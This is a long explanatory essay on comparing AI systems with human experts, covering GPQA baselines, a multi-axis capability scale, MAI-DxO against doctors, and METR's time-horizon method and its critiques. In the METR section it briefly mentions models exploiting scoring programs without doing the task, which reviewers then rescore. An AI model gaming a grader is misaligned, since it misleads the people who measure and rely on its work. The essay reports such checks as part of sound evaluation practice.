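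Excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards raises their score from 65% to 74%. The higher figure is probably a better estimate of what they knew, but model scores aren't adjusted for similar mistakes, so 65% is the fairer comparison.

Most companies report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and here the human scores are different again:

| Group | Questions | Score |
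|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders with web access | Wider set | 34% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | Diamond | 22% |
| In-field experts | Wider set | 65% |
| In-field experts, clear slips excluded | Wider set | 74% |
| PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 70% |
| In-field experts who checked the questions | Diamond | 81% |

The outsiders scored 22% on Diamond, which is below chance, because of how Rein and colleagues chose the questions. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), they included a question if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most of the outsiders didn't. If experts each get 65% of a set of equally hard questions right, and a test keeps only the questions that two particular experts both answered correctly, those two score 100% on the test, but a third expert still scores 65%. The real rule must have had exceptions, since the checkers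 scored 81%, but the selection still inflated their score. OpenAI's experts hadn't helped select the questions, so their 70% is the better baseline for Diamond.

Many comparisons use the wrong figure for human experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for example, reports 65% as the experts' score on the 198 Diamond questions, but the experts got that score on the wider set.

Models passed these baselines at different times. GPT-4 was already ahead of the outsiders when the test came out, with a score of 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% on Diamond, above the company's own experts but below the original checkers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models had passed the checkers too by the spring of 2025. AI therefore reached expert level on GPQA in either 2024 or 2025, depending on which group of experts is the baseline.

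An even earlier date is defensible, because the experts answered questions only in their own field, whereas a model answers all of them. A physicist who took the whole test would have expert knowledge for only the physics questions. If each field made up a third of the questions, she would score about 44%, slightly more than GPT-4 scored in 2023.

The best models now score so far above human experts that the choice of human baseline no longer matters. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI, which also tests models, has stopped running the benchmark on new ones (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). LabIndex, a tracking site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. A perfect model that could only guess on those would score about 94%, so either fewer questions are invalid or the best models have learned some of the wrong answers in the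 answer key.

### Human groups on the capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the scale that underlies the ECI. It treated each human group as another model in the data and used the same equation to estimate the group's capability from its test scores. The results are in the scale's original units, in which GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81.

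| Human group | Capability | Models near that level |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | slightly above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above every model in the data |

A skilled generalist is typically someone with advanced training in another subject, such as the non-experts in GPQA. A committee combines the results of several experts. Top performers are rare individuals, such as Olympiad medallists.

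Epoch's newer scores allow a rough update. One unit on this scale is about 24 ECI points, which puts the committee near 154 and the top performer near 191. Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, would be well above the committee but less than a quarter of the way from the committee to the top performer. The conversion is approximate because the lab left out some of the benchmarks in the original data.

It forecasts that models will reach the top performer's level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This looks a little early. At the pace Ho and colleagues found for the period since April 2024, models would reach that level about two and a half years after GPT-5, in early 2028.

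The positions of the human groups are much less certain than those of the models. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, incentives and tools. The lab estimates the committee's ability in research mathematics from a contest in which about 40 people, some of them exceptional undergraduates, had four and a half hours and internet access. Together, their teams solved 35% of the problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The lab also treats the two MATH results as scores on the hardest level of that test, although both people took problems from every level, which probably makes them look more capable than they are. The generalists' score on GPQA Diamond has the opposite bias, since the test's questions were chosen partly because outsiders failed them.

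When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average human scored above the domain expert. Researchers mostly test ordinary people on common-sense tasks, which used to be hard for AI, and experts on difficult science questions. The lab's equation rates a task as harder the worse models do on it, so people get high scores for doing things that nearly everyone can do. The lab avoided this problem by removing eight benchmarks from its main analysis. That is reasonable if the scale is meant to cover technical and scientific questions, as the lab says it is, but it means the "average human" score measures how an average person performs on tasks most people never do.

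One reader objected that the claims couldn't be true, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that matching experts on short, closed questions doesn't mean a model can replace them at work. The post already included this caveat, but the group names make it easy to forget.

### Four axes instead of one

By the end of August 2026, the lab had rebuilt the scale with four axes. Each model and human group now has four abilities, and each benchmark gives its own weight to each of them, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The lab named the axes after looking at which benchmarks define them:

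| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA | unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

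A single capability axis gives one date on which a model passes the domain expert. When four axes are used instead, models have already passed experts at science questions but are projected to match them at abstract puzzles only in spring 2027. The four-axis version also predicts held-out scores considerably better than the single-axis one. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in September, so the human lead at puzzles may already be smaller.

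Splitting the axis makes the shortage of data worse because there are now four abilities to estimate for every group, and the table of scores is only 6% full. The program gave a different answer each time it ran until the lab added two assumptions. The first is that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. The second is that experts are at least as good as generalists, and generalists at least as good as average people, at every skill. The second assumption is plausible for most tests, but it rules out the odd result from the first version, which placed average people above experts.

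Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, models are close to surpassing every group at agentic work but are still below the average person at abstract puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well.

The science axis also places even models from 2023 above the experts, which is odd because GPT-4 was far behind them on GPQA that year. Part of the explanation may be a test of hazardous chemistry on which experts scored only 43%, while the best model scored 81%. The lab concludes that its science tests mostly reward remembering facts from across a whole field, and most chemists will get mediocre scores on a test that covers all of chemistry.

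### Doctors against MAI-DxO

In medicine, for example, these choices affect how AI systems compare with working professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases, alongside an October paper in *Science*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described an earlier version of the system and how the test works.

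One medical benchmark uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system gets two or three sentences about a patient, then decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test. If a test isn't in the file, this model generates a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was the wrong choice. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and gives credit if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

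MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model plays five roles. For example, one role keeps a list of likely diseases and another argues against the leading diagnosis. When Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, most of the diagnostic ability was already in the model, since the harness raised accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%. The harness also cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

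The human baseline in that first study came from 21 generalist doctors in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted the 56 most recent cases by text chat, without search engines, colleagues or textbooks, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues had asked them to complete as many cases as possible. Their average score was 19.9%.

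Real doctors look things up, so critics could fairly object to a baseline that doesn't let them. In the *Science* version, the doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. Allowing references raised the human baseline by more than half, but MAI-DxO was still far ahead at 83%. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

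The emergency result is probably more informative about ordinary medicine. The journal publishes its cases because they are unusual and instructive, and they cover every specialty. A family doctor who met one of these patients would refer them to a specialist, which the test didn't allow. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that expecting one doctor to master the whole range is unrealistic, and ask whether the right comparison is with an individual physician or a hospital team. Neither study compared MAI-DxO with a hospital team.

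The test also leaves out other parts of a doctor's job. All the patients in the journal cases are ill, so the cases can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. The doctors couldn't see or examine anybody, which probably hurt their performance more than the language model's. Nobody received treatment, so the scores don't measure whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently, but the company hasn't given a start date.

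Some evidence already comes from real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers an April study, also in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel. The study included 76 emergency-room cases for which OpenAI's o1, by then more than a year old, gave a second opinion. This result makes it less likely that MAI-DxO's lead is due only to the simulation, although giving a second opinion is still much less than looking after a patient.

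### What "past expert level" can mean

Most claims that a model is past expert level mean that it beat the average score of qualified people who worked alone for a short time. Models have clearly done this on GPQA, and MAI-DxO has done it against generalist doctors.

Showing that a model is better than the best expert is harder. The best doctor in the first MAI-DxO study scored 41%, twice the average, but some of that was luck. Each doctor attempted about 36 cases, and if all 21 doctors had been equally skilled, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%. The sample is also unlikely to have included the world's best person for each case, a problem that also applies to Google DeepMind's top level.

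A team is even harder for an AI to beat if its members have different expertise. A hospital can send a puzzling blood result to a hematologist and a scan to a radiologist, so its ability depends on the best person available for each part of the problem. The researcher also has to decide whether the members work together or a computer combines their separate answers. People who work together can catch each other's mistakes, but they can also talk each other out of a correct answer.

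The remaining option is to compare a model with experts who have months to work on a task. None of the timed baselines above gave people more than a few hours per sitting, and even METR, which times people on much longer tasks, can rarely afford to pay experts for months. Time affects what people can do more than almost any other condition. With more time, a chemist who fails a GPQA question in half an hour could read the literature, ask a colleague or run an experiment. A model might therefore outperform a whole hospital's doctors at twelve-minute diagnosis and still do worse than one ordinary specialist who has a month to work on the case.

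## Measuring AI by how long the same task takes people

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people need to complete it. If programmers take two hours to fix a certain bug, fixing it is a two-hour task, and a model that succeeds at such tasks about half the time has a time horizon of two hours. Tasks can always get longer, so a time horizon could in principle keep rising after models have passed every exam.

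When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models were improving very quickly but still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as the work of a remote assistant. METR attributed this to AI agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they often have the skills for each step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a 69-step task only about half the time. If its error rate halves, it can complete tasks with about twice as many steps at the same success rate.

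### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

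METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean reduces the influence of one very slow person. METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

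Next, METR tries the model on practice tasks to find a suitable harness, then has it attempt each real task six times. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, so p / (1 − p) is its odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope, β, is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task's length doubles. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%. The odds there are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β.

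For example, suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the natural logarithm of the odds of success is −0.6 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. For an 80% chance of success, the odds must be 4, and their natural logarithm is 1.39. The task must be about 2.3 doublings (1.39/0.6) shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes.

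| Time people need | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This equation is almost the same as the one behind the ECI, but it uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty, so the result is in hours rather than arbitrary points. The equation doesn't use release dates either.

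### What a two-hour horizon means in practice

A two-hour horizon describes the human labor that a model might replace, not necessarily how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can write a program in one go and look fewer things up.

The person in this comparison is also new to the project. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most professionals rely on earlier conversations and know the code they are working on. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

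On tasks near its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded in all of its attempts at a task or failed in all of them, compared with about 60% expected if task length alone determined its chances. Repeating a failed attempt therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest, and six attempts at one task provide much less evidence than single attempts at six different tasks.

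Succeeding half the time is also not good enough for much real work. On the curve in the example, the chance of success reaches 99% only for tasks that take people about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need far more tasks to estimate them. One of the original paper's main researchers, in a list of the method's limits that METR published about nine months later, estimated that it would need roughly 300 very diverse tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model's 99% horizon would be zero.

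He is also wary of reading too much into the 80% horizon, because METR calculates it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If a new model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same at short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't got worse at anything.

Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes on those tasks.

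The measure fails for some work because the time a task takes people poorly predicts whether AI can do it. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. OpenAI found something similar on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price didn't predict whether models could do it. METR's researcher says he still doesn't know why, since a job's price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes.

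### How the original tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, many of which had been confusing or too easy to exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

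Changing the tasks changed the horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes relatively little of the difference to that. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster:

| Tasks and period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
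|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so it almost reaches the estimate from the original tasks. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the shortest period and fewer models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty levels. It considers the new set better overall, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

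The larger task set was adequate for only a few months. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote that the set was nearly saturated.

The intervals get so wide because the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and for a strong model only the longest tasks determine that point. If a model attempts 31 tasks of about equal length and the slope is again 0.6, solving 19 of them instead of 16 would raise its horizon by about 60%. If the model solves nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, and where it crosses depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

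In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's method had therefore reached the same obstacle as ordinary exams, but for a different reason. Thinking of a longer programming project doesn't require superhuman ability, but METR also has to build the project, make sure that a program can score it fairly, and pay people to do it. Timing four people on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, so 30 such tasks would take one person almost two and a half years of full-time work.

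### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new results for public models on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that matter for AI research and warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. They added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

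Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. This doubling rate is almost twice as fast as the long-run trend in METR's original data and within the range of the more recent estimates in the table.

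A rough check gives a similar pace. The horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, so these two estimates alone can't establish that Astra's horizon is longer, and the evidence for continued growth has to come from the whole series of models.

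Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. A work-week horizon therefore means that a model completes about half of the tasks that someone estimated would take a person a week, and people often misjudge how long a software project will take. The models still completed these tasks, and a model that can do so is extremely useful whether they would take a person three days or eight. But the exact horizon now depends much more on the accuracy of these estimates than it did when most tasks took people under an hour.

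### Tasks that a program can't score

All 228 tasks in version 1.1 have a scoring program, which makes them resemble the tasks developers use to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This requires a way to recognize success. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics, but is harder to apply to judgment tasks such as choosing a research direction, where a good choice might take a year to show results.

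METR's researcher had already acknowledged the problem. He argues that developers can train on anything with an automatic score, so a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance. METR had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program. For example, a programmer might reject a fix that makes the rest of the code harder to maintain, even if it passes every test.

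Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own work, so the scorers knew what they needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

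The same test also shows improvement. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Even so, none of the designs was useful, and Faisal's introduction states that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The bar for these ratings is probably lower than the standard for an evaluation that METR would actually run.

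In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret than a failed programming task because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so the obvious standard of comparison is other people's opinions. A model that agreed with the experts less often could be worse at philosophy, or its unusual views could be right. The first explanation is simpler and seems more likely at present, but it would become less reliable as models improved.

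There are also only a few judgment tasks, and grades such as "borderline above the bar" have no unit, so one can't calculate a doubling time from two such grades. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

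The update therefore supports the claim that models are improving exponentially at long tasks with checkable results. It also supports the claim that they are improving at one judgment task, but from a lower level and at an unknown rate. People often take a broader claim from METR's chart.

### Horizons on real work

OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is huge. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

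For those longer horizons, Naam uses an extrapolation from models' ECI scores rather than METR measurements. People estimated newer models' horizons this way after METR's chart stopped in May. Any error in converting ECI scores to horizons adds to the gap. His comparison is also at 80% success, where METR's estimates depend more on the shape of the curve than they do at 50%.

Real tasks also differ from METR's in ways that would shorten any horizon. METR tries to make sure its tasks are possible, but an employee may ask for something that nobody could do. If 15% of the requests at a company are impossible, an AI has to succeed on about 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the slope from the earlier example, this alone would cut its 80% horizon to a fifth. Naam discusses this objection, and a factor of five is much smaller than 33 or 41. Some of the gap probably does come from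 work that is messier and depends more on context than METR's tasks.

Naam's argument about growth matters more than his argument about levels. If real tasks were always 40 times harder, the horizon on them would still double every few months, but it would reach any given length later. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would imply. Four months is a short period, and employees may have assigned harder work as the models improved. If the gap kept widening for a year or two on a fixed sample of real tasks, it would be strong evidence that METR's trend applies mainly to tasks that are easy to score.

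### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's chart puts equal space between one hour and two hours, two and four, and so on, which makes each doubling look like an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI separately from its length. They then fitted a curve that could bend wherever the relationship between human time and AI difficulty changed.

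The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task in METR's set is only slightly harder for models than a typical two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their method by fitting it to most of the task families and predicting the models' results on the rest. It predicted these results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their horizon estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

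This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR estimates a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Frontier models crossed most of the easy stretch in those nine months, so the horizon would have grown unusually fast even if capability had improved at a constant rate. But this can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after models passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

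Their study relies on several assumptions, including that METR's tasks are representative of real ones and that METR measured human times well. They also warn that nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond the longest tasks they analyzed, which take people about 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch, where horizons would rise quickly with little improvement in capability, or a steep one, where they would barely rise. The work-week tasks from November are beyond the range they could check.

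Lewis, whose argument about equal intervals also applies to the ECI, has a more basic objection. He points out that a model's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with its total score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the score produces an exponential rise in the horizon. He thinks this is probably because a somewhat harder task can take people many times longer.

Suppose a test has tasks ranging in length from one minute to about 17 hours, which is ten doublings, with a tenth of the tasks in each doubling. Suppose also that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. A score of 50% then corresponds to a horizon of 32 minutes, 60% to about an hour and 70% to about two hours. If successive models gained ten percentage points every four months, the same models would show linear growth in their scores and exponential growth in their horizons, which would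 double every four months.

Hardly anyone believes that the seven-hour step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which added up to about five hours. Lewis points out that it would have been if every hour on METR's chart represented the same amount of capability.

Nguyen and Fithian's results give him some support. Their method estimates each model's general ability as well as its horizon, and doesn't convert the ability score into human time. When they stretched and shifted the ability scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore mostly show general ability on software tasks, much like the ECI, but on a scale labeled in hours.

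Measuring tasks in hours of human work is still useful, though. An employer who wants to hand over a week-long project cares whether the model can do it, even if the step from a day to a week reflects only a small gain in some underlying ability. Lewis's argument is a good reason not to infer from an exponentially growing time horizon that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent, but it doesn't undermine the observation that models complete much longer tasks than they did a year ago.

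### How far errors in the human times matter

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few people or is an estimate. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published nine days after METR's update. The analysis estimates how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and the doubling times.

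Individual horizons are quite uncertain. Counting the attempts in which people failed raises them by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish it. METR leaves these attempts out, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than the intended comparison group, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

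The doubling time stays within 10% of the original in every version of the analysis. This is expected when errors affect short and long tasks alike. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, so the number of doublings between any two models stays the same.

Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious because they distort the measured rate of progress. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then be longer than METR thinks, and progress would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

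METR's researcher similarly defends the long-run trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the trend much. He says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He also has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half or six and a half hours, and thinks there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. He does stand by the pace of improvement on software and research tasks over several years.

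That defense is weaker for recent progress. Going from GPT-4's four minutes or so to 40 hours takes more than nine doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of its week-long tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings isn't real, and the true doubling time is about 12% longer than measured. But going from Opus 4.5's five hours to 40 hours takes only three doublings, so the same mistake would remove a third of them and make the doubling time 50% longer. METR's researcher credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out, about the version before 1.1, that missing human times for long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Since most of the times in the new set are estimates, the concern applies even more to 2026.

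It is also unclear what kind of curve the horizons follow. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the earlier task results, including a steady exponential, a curve that speeds up and a curve that levels off, and finds that all four fit equally well. METR replies that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't try to fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

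According to the same reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. The size of this correction is debatable, because METR fits its curve to results that already include both easy and hard tasks of each length. Still, the problem is another reason to treat the 80% figures with more caution than the 50% ones, especially when planning to give an AI work that nobody will check.

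## Whether AI systems could level off near human experts

METR's time horizons show no sign of a plateau so far, but they can't rule out a later one. Another approach is to ask whether something in the way models learn would stop them near the level of human experts. A common argument that it would runs as follows:

1. Language models learn from what people have written.
2. A perfect imitator is no better than what it imitates.
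3. So progress will end at about the level of the best human authors.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same expectation, that a model trained to reproduce human data might not outperform the people who produced it.

Both premises are partly true. Models begin by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. But the text also includes tide tables, match results and error messages, which nobody made up, and developers then train models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The claim about imitators is true of a model that copies one person, since a perfect copy of a chess player blunders as often as the player does. The claim is much less obviously true of a model that learns from millions of people, each of whom knows things the others don't.

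The conclusion also assumes that a copy has no other advantages. If a company could run a thousand exact copies of a chemist in parallel, each working fifty times as fast, they would finish almost any project sooner than the original chemist.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The writer of a detective novel knows who did it, but a reader who wants to predict the name in the last chapter has to work it out from the clues. Similarly, scientists run an experiment and copy the result into their paper, while a model that predicts the paper word by word has to guess the result from the description of the method.

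Some text is far harder to predict than to write. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the two primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty.

A perfect predictor of human text would therefore be far more capable than any human author. But training may never produce one, because a model can lower its average error by getting better at millions of easier patterns while still failing at factoring. A good predictor should also continue a mediocre essay in a mediocre way, so any ability it has beyond the author's is useful only if developers find a way to bring it out.

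### Pooling removes individual errors

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³, or 34%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44%). With five advisers, the majority is right 84% of the time, and this approaches 100% as more advisers are added.

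The advisers' mistakes are rarely independent, though. Suppose they all learned the same error from the same textbook, so that everyone is wrong on a fifth of the questions and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote can't exceed 80%, however many advisers there are. Voting makes things worse on questions that most people get wrong. If three independent advisers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Pooling should therefore help most with careless slips and least at the edge of a field, where the majority view may be wrong.

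A language model can do something similar without holding a vote. It gives each possible next word, or chess move, a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among four bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model copies the players and picks the good move 40% of the time. At 0.25, it picks that move 93% of the time.

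Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained three small models on transcripts of online chess games, limiting the players' ratings to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. At a low temperature, the first model played at a rating of around 1500. The second also played above its limit, but the third didn't, probably because stronger players make less varied mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved mathematically that low-temperature sampling can enable a model to outperform the people it learns from.

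The experiment clearly shows that an imitator can outperform its sources. But a rating of 1500 is still about a thousand points below a grandmaster's, so pooling sources seems to raise the limit on an imitator's performance without removing it.

### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It started with the rules and random moves.

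For each position, its neural network outputs p, a probability for every legal move, and v, a prediction of who will win, from −1 to 1. Before moving, the program uses p and v to explore 1,600 continuations. This search produces better move probabilities, π, because it can discover that a tempting move loses. When the game ends, the program knows the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

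(z − v)² − Σ π log p

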